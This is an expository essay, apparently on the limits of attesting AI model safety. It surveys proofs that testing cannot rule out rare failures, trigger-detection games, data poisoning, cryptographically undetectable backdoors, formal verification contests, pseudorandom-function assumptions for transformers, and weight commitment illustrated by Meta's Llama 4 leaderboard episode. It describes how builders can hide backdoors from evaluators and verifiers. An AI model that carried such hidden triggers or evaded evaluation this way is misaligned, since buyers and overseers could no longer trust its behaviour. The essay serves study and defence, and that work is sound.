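To prove this, suppose a coin toss determines how the circuit behaves. On heads, it never fails. On tails, it fails exactly on a random run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, with inputs read as whole numbers. This circuit needs a number of gates proportional to n, because it only has to compare its input with the two ends of the run. The T queries hit the run with probability at most T(2M + 1)/2^n, which the condition keeps to at most 1/4. So with probability at least 3/4, the evaluator sees no failure whichever way the coin fell. The true number of failures is then either 0 or 2M + 1, and no single estimate is within M of both. The evaluator is therefore wrong at least half the time in these cases, and at least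 3/8 of the time overall, which is more than the permitted 1/3.

With M = 0, the run is a single number and the result covers the one-input case, where 2^n/4 queries are too few to count the failures exactly. For a larger tolerance, suppose the inputs have 64 bits and n = 64 is large enough for the theorem to apply. An evaluator with 2.3 trillion queries still cannot tell whether the circuit fails on no inputs or on two million. Two million out of 2^64 is about one input in nine trillion, so this uncertainty does not matter for an average-case claim.

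The number of queries can be far larger than the number of bits needed to describe the circuit, so an evaluator who could read the description would have much less material to go through. The theorem does not limit such an evaluator, and the next two approaches depend on that access. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks and transformers but prove theirs only for circuits.

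### Catching a trigger when it arrives

If an evaluator can't show in advance that no bad input exists, recognising one when it arrives may be enough. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The attacker chooses a distribution D and an honest function f from the class. A random draw from D then determines the trigger. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a second function from the class that disagrees with f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of D. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can run the function and read its full description.

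The class of one-input functions is easy to defend, even though testing is hopeless for it. An unaltered one-input function nearly always answers no on a random input, so the altered function has to answer yes on the trigger. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever the function answers yes.

Christiano and colleagues obtain different results for different classes and different amounts of computing power.

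| Class and conditions | Can the defender detect the trigger? |
|---|---|
| Any class, defender with unlimited computing time | Yes, with confidence approaching 1, exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension |
| Classes that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples | Yes, in reasonable time, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time needed to run the tree once |
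| Circuits of moderate size | Not in reasonable time, if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold |
| Moderate-size circuits with few layers (logarithmic depth) | Open |

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and ends at a leaf, which contains the answer. The defence for trees checks how many tests the input went through to reach its leaf. A backdoor that is hardly ever triggered has to be at the end of a long path, and ordinary inputs rarely get that far.

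The negative result for circuits depends on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are unreadable. An attacker who can do this can give the defender the complete circuit without revealing the trigger. A network with a billion weights is large enough for this kind of construction. The result for unlimited computing time does not help with such a network either. With a VC dimension of at least a billion, its guarantee holds only when ε is well below one in a billion, so it would not cover the earlier example of a model that leaks on one record in a million.

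In the game, the trigger is also chosen at random, which favours the defender. Christiano and colleagues introduced this rule because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. A dishonest supplier can choose the trigger, so the positive results don't directly apply to that case. They are more relevant to an outsider who must plant a backdoor that fires on a specific input, such as one patient's record.

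Kaneko's paper of October 2026 follows up this work for a different kind of attack, in which the backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned training examples. His main observation is that when training installs a trigger from labelled examples, the model has learnt to recognise that trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore repeat the training run and obtain a recogniser of similar accuracy. Poisoning cannot install a trigger that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

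Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two triggers that each depended on a secret key. When the key was simple, a single secret position in the text, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance level when the key made recognition as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

This is useful to an honest builder who worries about training data from elsewhere, but much less useful against a dishonest builder, who can write the weights directly. Kaneko excludes that case and notes that existing cryptographic backdoors are inserted in such ways. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which access to the weights does not provide.

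In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues look for ways to remove a backdoor from a suspect model without finding it, and with less computation than training a new model would take. According to Christiano and colleagues, the efficient methods cover restricted classes, such as functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. The corrected answers are accurate on average, so the guarantee again does not cover every input.

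### Frozen weights, limited depth and no memory

Bilar also names restrictions that are not stated in terms of the VC dimension. One is to freeze the weights so that the model does not keep learning in use. Otherwise, the model that was tested may no longer exist a week later. However, freezing does not shrink the class while the builder is still choosing the weights, and the rest of the configuration can still change.

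Another option is to restrict depth, the number of computing steps that must run in sequence. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows in proportion to its number of layers, so cutting 100 layers to 10 while keeping the same number of weights reduces it by roughly a factor of ten. That helps little when the starting requirement is a trillion records. Bounding depth matters more because it limits which functions a network can compute at all, and may rule out pseudorandom ones.

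A depth limit also restricts a model much less if the model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, as current language models do when they reason at length. Yang and colleagues show that if an evaluator checks every written step against a reference, and not just the final answer, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Long reasoning therefore adds little to this number, which is already impractical for a large model.

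Bilar's calculations for cooperative systems also assume that the system has no memory between requests. If the billing model keeps notes on recent patients and consults them for the next record, one misleading note can cause twenty wrong codes in a row. The model's 1,000 answers are then no longer independent pieces of evidence.

As a rule of thumb for this case, Bilar suggests counting n dependent observations as n/τ independent ones. Here τ is the system's *mixing time*, roughly the number of requests after which its state no longer depends noticeably on where it started. If the billing model has a mixing time of 20 requests, 1,000 records count as about 50 independent ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time, this raises the standard error of the measured rate from 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points.

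Bilar calls this a heuristic, and a proof would need conditions on how the state changes from one request to the next. The heuristic is reasonable for a system whose state drifts and in which the effect of earlier requests fades. It fails if that effect persists, as in a model that counts its requests and starts to misbehave after the ten-thousandth. Such a system has an effectively infinite mixing time, and a dishonest builder could easily make one. The evaluator can avoid the problem by restarting the system before each record, provided that the hospital will do the same in use, since otherwise the test covers a different configuration from the one the hospital runs.

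### Proving a property for every input

*Formal verification* is the main way to establish a claim about every input without trying each one. A program called a verifier reads the network's weights and tries to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a specified region.

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Eleven teams took part in the latest one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each task consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. In a typical task, the network reads handwritten digits, and the verifier is given one image of, say, a 7. The verifier has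 to show that the network still answers 7 for every image whose pixels differ from the original by no more than a given amount, and there are far too many such images to test one by one.

The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines bound calculation with case splitting. It starts from the permitted range of each pixel and calculates limits on what each layer can produce, through to the output. If even the least favourable output values leave 7 ahead of every other digit, the proof is complete. The first bounds are usually too loose for this, so the tool splits the problem into cases, for example one where a particular ReLU unit is on and one where it is off, and computes tighter bounds for each. It continues until it has proved every case, found an image that breaks the property, or run out of time.

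Splitting makes size an obstacle because a network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off. Good bounds eliminate most of these combinations early, but no method does so reliably for every network.

The 2026 competition included both small and fairly large networks. One benchmark uses the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, which have 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights each. They take only five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so a region can cover a whole class of encounters. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A large network can be manageable if the region is so small that few of its units can switch, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to difficulty. A network's inclusion in the competition also does not mean that any tool proved every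 property asked of it. And a proof that covers every input in a small neighbourhood of one photograph is a very modest claim.

Under the competition's scoring rules, a tool earns 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that violates the property, which anyone can check by running the network. A tool that reports a proof does not have to provide comparable evidence, and its result stands if no rival finds a counterexample. An evaluator who accepted a proof from a supplier's verifier as an attestation would therefore be trusting the supplier's software. It would be safer to run one or more independent verifiers on the actual weights.

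Rounding is another weak point. Many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round at each step, and two programs that run the same network may round differently. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both counted as correct. Under the 2026 rules, an input has to satisfy the conditions exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that the details of the computation can still determine which side of a boundary a very close input falls on. A careful claim about every input would therefore name the software and the numerical settings.

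#### Why "writes correct code" resists proof

A verifier needs both conditions as formulas about numbers, such as "every pixel differs by at most 0.01" and "the score for 7 is the highest". In 2026 the competition introduced a more expressive language for properties, which allows non-linear operations and several networks in one property, but a user still has to write down exactly what the network must do.

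The claim that a model writes correct code is hard to state formally. The inputs are all the requests a programmer might type, and no formula separates sensible requests from nonsense. The condition on the output is even harder to specify, because a program is correct only relative to what the person wanted, which varies between requests and often isn't fully stated. The faulty hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified show how often experienced people fail to specify correct behavior even for a single problem. Even with a perfect specification for every request, no algorithm could decide for every program whether it meets its specification.

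A more promising approach is to check the program instead of the model. If the model supplies a proof with its code, a small, well-understood checker can confirm that the program meets its specification. This works however large or opaque the model is. The buyer gets a guarantee for each program that passes, but no guarantee of how often the model will produce a passing program.

### How much performance a restricted model gives up

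The accuracy lost by restricting the model class depends heavily on the task, and for some predictions from tables of data it is close to zero. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid examined COMPAS, commercial software that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. COMPAS could use 137 features of a person and was right about 65% of the time. A linear rule with two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time. A court that switched to this rule would have lost no accuracy. The rule is also easy to read, and it is easy to test because linear rules with two features have VC dimension 3. Neither model is accurate enough for the form of Blumer's bound given above, which requires a test without mistakes, but the variant that allows mistakes would apply.

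Restricting the model can reduce accuracy more when the inputs are images. Müller and colleagues, in *Certified Training* (2023), trained networks so that a verifier could prove their answers stable under small changes to the pixels. On handwritten digits, this barely reduced accuracy. With changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, the network was right on about 99% of test images, and the verifier could prove the answer stable for about 98%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, ordinary networks are right more than 95% of the time. The verifiable network was right on about 79% when the permitted change was 2 steps out of 255, and the verifier could prove the answer stable for 63%. At 8 steps the figures fell to about 52% and 35%, so a buyer who insisted on proofs at that level would have to accept a model that gets nearly half the photographs wrong.

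The hospital's two tasks differ in the same way. A scorecard might well decide on surcharges if the 99 features are already in a table. It isn't suited to reading a doctor's free-text notes, which is why the hospital wants a language model. The language model could extract the features and the scorecard could make the decision, but the extraction would be as hard to vouch for as before.

Restricting the output can be much easier than restricting the network. Suppose the hospital adds a short program that passes on the model's reply only if it is an entry in the official list of billing codes. Then no reply can contain a patient's name, whatever the input or weights, and anyone can confirm this by reading the program. Billing accuracy does not suffer, because a reply that is not on the list would have been wrong anyway. A determined builder could still leak information through the choice of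 billing code, up to about 16 bits per reply with a list of 70,000 codes.

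## Assuming the model class cannot compute pseudorandom functions

The class of language models is far too large for a VC bound to be useful. Bilar's second strategy accepts a large class but assumes that no model in it can efficiently compute a pseudorandom function. Under this assumption, a builder cannot use such a function to place failures where no efficient tester can predict them. Restricting the class this way seems not to reduce performance on practical tasks such as hospital billing, which don't require pseudorandom outputs. However, the assumption is unnecessary for claims about average performance, too weak to support claims about every input, and probably false for the models that people buy.

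### The exact assumption

No single model can be pseudorandom, because a tester who had a copy would recognise it. Pseudorandomness is a property of a collection of models from which the builder picks one with a secret key. Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, give a definition that fits this case. The builder draws a model g from the class according to some random rule. A tester B puts questions to an unknown function and then outputs 1 or 0. The rule gives a PRF with security (t, ε) if every tester of size at most t satisfies

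|Pr[B outputs 1 when questioning g] − Pr[B outputs 1 when questioning f]| ≤ ε,

where f is a truly random function.

Bilar assumes that no rule for drawing models from the class has this property. For every rule, some tester of size t can tell the difference, though different rules may need different testers.

The assumption is useful only if it holds for a t within the evaluator's compute budget. A function may look random to someone with a laptop but not to someone with a data centre, and a builder only needs one that looks random with the compute the evaluator actually has.

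### What pseudorandomness adds for a builder

Suppose a billing model gives wrong codes on 10% of records, and its builder used a pseudorandom function to scatter these failures. A random sample of 100 fresh records will contain no failures about once in 38,000 attempts. The figure is the same if the model instead fails on every patient over 80 and these patients make up 10% of the records. How quickly random tests find a failure depends only on the share of records that fail, so scattering failures cannot hide them when that share is large.

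Scattering does make the failures harder to explain. An evaluator who finds ten wrong codes, all for very old patients, will guess the pattern and can test the guess on ten more such records. If a PRF scatters the failures, an efficient evaluator can't find a pattern, so the first ten failures don't help locate the eleventh. This matters most when failures are rare, because the evaluator then needs millions of random tests to find each one.

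A builder can get some of this protection without a PRF. The adaptive bound in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses a scattering function that reveals no useful pattern to an evaluator who asks m questions, whatever computing power the evaluator has. The function requires storing m random numbers, each long enough to label any possible input. For the 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, each number takes up about 200 bytes. A million questions would require 200 megabytes, a tenth of the space taken by a billion 16-bit weights. A PRF replaces these numbers with a short key and withstands any feasible number of questions. Ruling out PRFs therefore mainly helps an evaluator who can ask more questions than the model has space to store random numbers for.

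A very small failure region can escape testing without being scattered. For example, no feasible amount of testing can reliably detect the failure in a function that outputs yes on exactly one input. Yet the class of such functions contains no PRF, because a tester who queries 20 inputs will almost certainly get 20 noes, whereas a random function would give about ten.

### When someone with a key chooses the inputs

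If a region of inputs is scattered independently of the users, their requests will fall in it as rarely as test inputs do. Srivastava's trapdoor theorem covers the case where someone directs requests into the region.

The theorem uses a *trapdoor one-way function*. Anyone with its description can compute it forwards, but only someone with an extra secret, the trapdoor, can feasibly reverse it. Srivastava considers three parties. The model can compute the function internally, the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, and the deployment environment prepares the requests in real use and holds the trapdoor. Under the theorem, some class of models and some pair of input distributions have two properties. First, every request in real use triggers the unsafe behaviour, while a random test of matching length does so with probability 2^(−n), where n is the security length in bits. Second, no efficient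 evaluator can tell the unsafe model from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing at random.

In the earlier notation, ε is practically zero and δ is 1, the worst combination for an evaluator. But this happens only if the holder of the secret prepares the requests. A hospital whose own staff type the requests doesn't face this problem, though it might if it also buys the supplier's software for formatting them.

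The theorem also requires that the evaluator cannot compute the function forwards. Otherwise, the evaluator could immediately produce a triggering input and expose the model with one query. Srivastava says this and adds that the result does not apply if the model calls a function that the public can also call. An evaluator who has the weights and can find the function in them could also compute it forwards, so the theorem applies only to black-box testing.

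The proof has a gap. It assumes that an evaluator without forward access cannot know any of the function's values, but one-wayness does not guarantee that. RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, maps 1 to 1 under every key, so anyone can know that value without access. The argument needs a function whose values are unpredictable without the key, such as a pseudorandom function (PRF). The theorem's conclusion still holds, because cryptographers know how to build PRFs from any one-way function and the environment could hold the same key as the model. But the repaired proof requires the model to compute a PRF, which Bilar's assumption rules out.

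### Failures that survive a reading of the weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details.

The general theorem in this work uses *digital signatures*, although Srivastava describes the work as using PRFs. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. Knowing how the check works doesn't enable someone without the private key to produce a valid signature, so forward access doesn't help here, although it does with Srivastava's construction.

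Assuming only that one-way functions exist, the theorem shows that every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box tester can distinguish from it. Seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Even an evaluator with the full description of the model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the backdoor mechanism, so an evaluator who reads the weights carefully might notice something odd and reject the model without finding such an input.

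A second pair of theorems rules out that possibility for two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer, whose weights the training algorithm draws at random and leaves unchanged. The dishonest company follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and interferes only with the random numbers. Even an evaluator who sees all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell the resulting network from an honest one. The theorem for networks of cosine units assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie newer encryption standards, are hard to solve. The theorem for ReLU units assumes the same of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

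These theorems also limit formal verification. In a backdoored network of this kind, every input has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer. An efficient verifier cannot distinguish these networks from honest ones. If it never certifies a backdoored network as robust (zero soundness error), it must also reject nearly every honest network that the same algorithm produces (completeness error close to one). The argument does not apply to verifiers that take exponential time, which may be practical for small networks.

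Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is reasonable advice about risk, but their strongest theorems do not cover deep networks in which training changes every layer. The paper leaves open whether backdoors of the second kind would survive such training.

They also study a defence that does not require finding the backdoor. The buyer runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This prevents changes much smaller than the noise from having a large effect, whoever built the model. But a builder who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. The method also suits photographs better than billing records, where a random change to one digit may turn one diagnosis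 into another.

Bilar's assumption doesn't exclude this kind of failure, because it is only about what models in a given class can compute. Signing happens outside the model, which only has to check the signature, and a class too weak to compute a PRF may still be able to do that. A stronger assumption, that PRFs do not exist at all, would rule out digital signatures too, since each exists exactly when one-way functions do.

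### Would the assumption be enough?

Bilar offers the link between PRFs and hidden failures as an analogy, without a formal reduction. He also leaves open the converse question of whether attestation becomes tractable if a class contains no PRFs. Oliveira and Santhanam's work partly answers this by relating the absence of PRFs to learning.

Their learner may query an unknown yes-no function on any inputs of n bits. It must then output a *hypothesis*, a program that predicts the function's answers. The error is the share of all 2^n inputs on which the hypothesis is wrong. The results cover what they call typical circuit classes, a standard list that runs from very shallow circuits to general ones.

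One direction was already known. Suppose that, for some t(n) between n and 2^n/n², there is a learner of size t(n) that, for every function in the class, outputs a hypothesis with error at most 1/3 with probability at least 1 − 1/n. Then, for large n, the class contains no PRF with security (poly(t(n)), 1/10), where poly(t(n)) means any fixed power of t(n). This is because a tester can run the learner on an unknown function and check its predictions on new inputs. The predictions will be right at least two thirds of the time for a function in the class, but only about half the time for a random one.

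The converse is new. Let t(n) be at most 2^(O(n)), and suppose that for every k and all large enough n, the circuits of size n^k in the class contain no PRF with security (poly(t(n)), 1/10). Then for every k, every a > 0 and all large enough n, there is a learner of size at most 2^(n^a) that learns every function computed by a circuit of size n^k in the class. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, its hypothesis is wrong on at most a 1/n^k fraction of inputs.

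To prove this, Oliveira and Santhanam set up a game in which one player picks a function from the class and the other picks a tester to distinguish it from a random function. Without PRFs, every random mixture of functions can be distinguished by some tester. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single mixture of testers therefore works against every function in the class. A version of the theorem for small mixtures keeps the combined tester to a manageable size. They then turn this tester into a learner. The learner uses the unknown function f to build a family of functions, still within the class, that would look random if f were hard to predict. Because the tester distinguishes this family from random functions, the learner can reconstruct a good approximation of f.

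So, roughly, each of these classes either allows subexponential learning or can compute strong PRFs. An evaluator could make little use of this, though. For a record of 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters) and a = 1/2, the learner may have size 2^100, or about 10^30. The theorem allows smaller a, but only for large enough n, and it doesn't specify how large. The learner exists, but the minimax theorem gives no efficient way to find it, which Oliveira and Santhanam name as the obstacle to a result about ordinary algorithms.

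Another difficulty is that the error weights all inputs equally, and almost every string of 10,000 bits is gibberish. A hypothesis could therefore be wrong about every real patient record and still be right on more than 99.99% of strings.

For claims about average performance, a learner is unnecessary anyway, because fresh tests work whether or not the class contains PRFs.

Approximate learning is too weak to support claims about every input. With n = 128 and k = 2, the hypothesis may be wrong on 2^114 inputs, and a model that leaks a name on one of them would look the same as a model that never does. Full access to the model does not necessarily help either. Formulas that join many short either-or conditions with "and" belong to a class too weak to contain strong PRFs. But deciding whether such a formula ever outputs yes is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a method that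 is efficient in every case. Existing programs solve many large instances that arise in practice, but a dishonest builder could look for one that they don't solve.

Learnability can still help while the model is in use. In the game studied by Christiano and colleagues, if the class is efficiently learnable from random examples, a defender can recognise a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives. Oliveira and Santhanam's learner does not meet that condition, because it chooses its own queries, weights errors on all strings equally and may take subexponential time.

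### Do real architectures satisfy it?

Complexity theorists classify functions by the circuits that compute them. A class contains circuits for every input length n, and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of n. The classes in the table differ mainly in the kinds of gates they allow and the number of layers.

| Class | Circuits | Learnable? | PRFs? | Corresponding transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
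| AC0 | A fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | Yes, in quasi-polynomial time | None that withstand quasi-polynomial testers | Contains those in which each attention head looks at one position |
| TC0 | A fixed number of layers of threshold gates | Not in subexponential time, under cryptographic assumptions | Yes, under such assumptions | Contains ordinary transformers of limited precision, without written intermediate steps |
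| General circuits | Any number of layers | Not efficiently, if one-way functions exist | Yes, if one-way functions exist | Contains transformers that write out intermediate steps |

Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved the result for AC0. They showed that a sum of simple terms, each depending on only a few input bits, approximates any such circuit well. A learner can estimate the terms from random examples. This takes *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning n raised to a power of log n, which is much less than exponential but not necessarily practical. For n = 10,000, even n^(log₂ n) is about 10^53.

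Later work extended quasi-polynomial learning to circuits that can also count modulo a prime number. In 2016, Oliveira and Santhanam called it a major open problem whether any non-trivial learning is possible beyond that. They also showed that a learning algorithm for TC0, the class of small constant-depth threshold circuits, would prove a lower bound of a kind complexity theorists have long sought, even if it only slightly beat brute force. The bound is that some problems solvable by randomised algorithms in exponential time have no such circuits. Proving Bilar's assumption for a rich class in the obvious way, by exhibiting a learner, would therefore require a major mathematical advance.

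The advance probably isn't possible for TC0. TC0 circuits are built from threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1, much like a simple artificial neuron. Naor and Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions in TC0 under standard assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring large numbers. If those assumptions hold, Bilar's assumption is false for TC0.

The circuit class a transformer belongs to depends on its attention mechanism. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022 that transformers stay within AC0 if each attention head attends to exactly one position. A supplier could satisfy a version of the assumption with such a model, but the model would be unable to compare some simple totals, because no AC0 circuit can determine whether more than half of the bits in a long input are 1. Ordinary attention averages over many positions and can compute this majority. Merrill and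 Sabharwal showed in 2023 that ordinary transformers stay within TC0 if the precision of their numbers grows only logarithmically with input length.

That is an upper bound, meaning that some threshold circuit can compute whatever the transformer computes, but the transformer might not be able to compute everything in TC0. The bound alone therefore neither proves that some transformer computes a PRF nor rules it out, and the evaluator would need it ruled out.

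There is good reason to think that transformers can compute pseudorandom functions (PRFs). On whole numbers, the difference of two ReLU units behaves exactly like a threshold gate, so ReLU networks of fixed depth can simulate threshold circuits of similar depth. Every transformer layer contains a small network of such units or close relatives. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with an idealised form of averaging attention compute exactly what a standard, uniform version of TC0 computes, if they may add blank filler tokens to their input. Together with Naor and Reingold's theorem, this implies that the idealised model can compute PRFs when the key is part of the input.

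There is also a more direct demonstration. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues (2024) placed cryptographic functions directly in the weights of transformers.

Step-by-step reasoning removes the limit on depth. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer allowed to write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. These include computing any PRF that exists, because PRFs are by definition efficient to compute. Common programming languages also come with keyed functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom, and a model with a code tool can call them. Since a configuration includes its tools, the assumption is almost certainly false for an agent that can run code, whatever its architecture.

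Written steps and tool calls leave a record. A hospital that kept the full record could search it for unexplained calculations. It would then need to assume only that the model cannot compute a pseudorandom function between one written token and the next. The record is less helpful if the supplier shows only a summary of the reasoning.

The classes are an imperfect guide because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, while an evaluator tests one model of a fixed size, for which "polynomial" has no meaning. A usable assumption must be concrete, for example that for any collection of networks with a billion weights, a tester who performs 2^80 operations can distinguish a randomly chosen member from a random function. The asymptotic results neither prove nor disprove such a statement, though Draguns and colleagues' work makes it hard to believe.

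### Learned functions and constructed functions

A defender of the assumption could reply that builders usually train a model by gradient descent instead of choosing its function directly. Gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors on examples, and it may never produce a PRF even if the architecture could compute one.

Kaneko's argument about poisoned training data supports this when the data contain only the function's inputs and outputs. If an efficient procedure could learn to predict a PRF's outputs from such examples, it could also distinguish the PRF from a random function, which the definition of a PRF rules out.

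In his experiments, training failed to install the harder of two secret triggers. The language models memorised many examples without learning the rule. After training with 10,000 triggers, they classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but only 50% to 51% of new ones.

The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, too short for the harder trigger to have full cryptographic strength. Kaneko attributes the failure to a weakness of gradient training, which also fails on parity functions, although a computer can easily learn those by solving linear equations. Gradient training therefore seems to fail on some functions that are much simpler than a PRF. This supports the defender, at least for models trained on plain examples of a function's answers.

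Language models also learn from explanations. A textbook that explains a cipher step by step, with worked examples, contains much more information than a list of the cipher's outputs, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover such material. An honestly trained model that can follow written instructions could in principle compute a PRF when a user supplies the key. This would contradict the assumption as Bilar states it, but it would not be a hidden failure. The hospital needs to know whether a PRF controls the billing model's mistakes, and the model's ability to compute one on request doesn't show whether one does.

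The more serious problem for the defence is that Bilar proposed the assumption for cases where the builder wants to deceive. That builder can set some or all of the weights by hand instead of relying on training to find the function. If the builder already has the function, the evaluator learns little from evidence that gradient descent fails to find it.

A buyer cannot be sure of erasing a constructed function by training the model further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same answer on every input and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever the buyer trains it to do. The buyer would probably notice that such a model never learnt anything.

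The defence would be stronger if the supplier could prove that the weights came from an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs of this kind. The proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the computation, since their second type of backdoor requires control only of the random numbers. The buyer could supply these numbers, or several parties could generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach suits a supplier who only provides computing power for a procedure the buyer has chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case in which the supplier also provides the expertise, as when a hospital buys a finished billing model.

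## Committing to the weights before testing

A buyer of a finished model usually cannot check how the supplier made it, but can insist that it is the same model that passed the test. Suppliers sometimes test one model and release another. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone can download. The company announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. That put Maverick above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then discovered that the Maverick on LMArena was not the one Meta had released.

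LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, it said that the tested version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena then added the released version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct (Digital Watch, *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*). The experimental version had ranked second. On 12 April the released one ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

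The ranks exaggerate the difference, because scores on LMArena are often so close that a small change moves a model many places. Meta had also made a partial disclosure in its announcement, which, as Willison quotes it, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

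If LMArena had listed a hash of the tested weights beside the score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have found the mismatch in minutes. Bilar's third strategy, which dyb summarises as hashing the weights before testing, would also set when the builder must publish the hash.

### The protocol in order

1. The builder combines the weights with a random string and computes the hash of the result.
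2. The builder publishes the hash with a date. The parties also fix the claimed rate, the distribution D, the scoring rules and the pass mark.
3. The evaluator draws fresh tests from D.
4. The committed model answers the tests and the evaluator scores the answers.
5. The evaluator publishes the result next to the hash, whether the model passed or failed.
6. Anyone who later receives the weights and the random string recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

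The random string in step 1 prevents others from finding out whether a supplier is reselling a freely available model. Nobody could guess a new model's weights, even without the string. Step 6 works only for people who hold the weights, so a hospital that uses the model over the internet needs some other proof that the committed model produced the answers it receives.

The guarantee depends on step 2 coming before step 3. Call a model bad if its true success rate is well below the claimed one. Any particular bad model has only a small probability of passing a random test. But if the model class is rich, *some* bad model will almost certainly pass any given test, because the class contains one that has memorised the answers. A builder who sees the test before committing can look for that model, whereas one who commits first has to pick a single model, which will probably fail the test if it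 is bad. Restricting the model class protects a known test by leaving the builder few bad models to choose from. Commitment works however large the class is, because the test only has to catch the one model the builder committed to.

The builder must also not have seen the test cases before, even if they are drawn after the commitment. Suppose the hospital gives the supplier its archive of 100,000 records as training data and then draws the test from that archive. The supplier could have committed to a model that memorised the archive, which would pass the test but fail on every future patient. Using records of patients who arrive after the date on the hash avoids this problem. A public lottery can choose among those records so that neither party can pick easy or hard cases.

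Step 5 matters because a builder can commit to many models and advertise the one that passes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, found that Meta tested 27 anonymous models there in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release. The site let companies test models without publishing the results. If each of 27 bad models has a 1% chance of passing its own fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 24%. Only attempts at the official test need recording, because private rehearsals on the builder's own records reveal nothing about tests that nobody has drawn yet.

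### When the audit data come before the commitment

Some cryptographic systems let a builder prove a model's accuracy to an auditor without showing the model. They use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true but reveal nothing else. The builder commits to a model, then proves that this model gets, say, 95% of the auditor's records right. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined nine such systems and judged six at least partly vulnerable to a dishonest builder. Three are vulnerable as described. The descriptions of the other three don't make clear when the builder sees the audit data, but they mention audits on public datasets, which a builder could study before committing to a model.

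The proof shows that the committed model does well on the listed records, and the commitment ties the builder to that model, but neither covers any other record. A builder who knows the list in advance can therefore commit to a model like Bilar's s₁ and keep using it as promised. Luck and colleagues do not claim that this breaks the cryptography.

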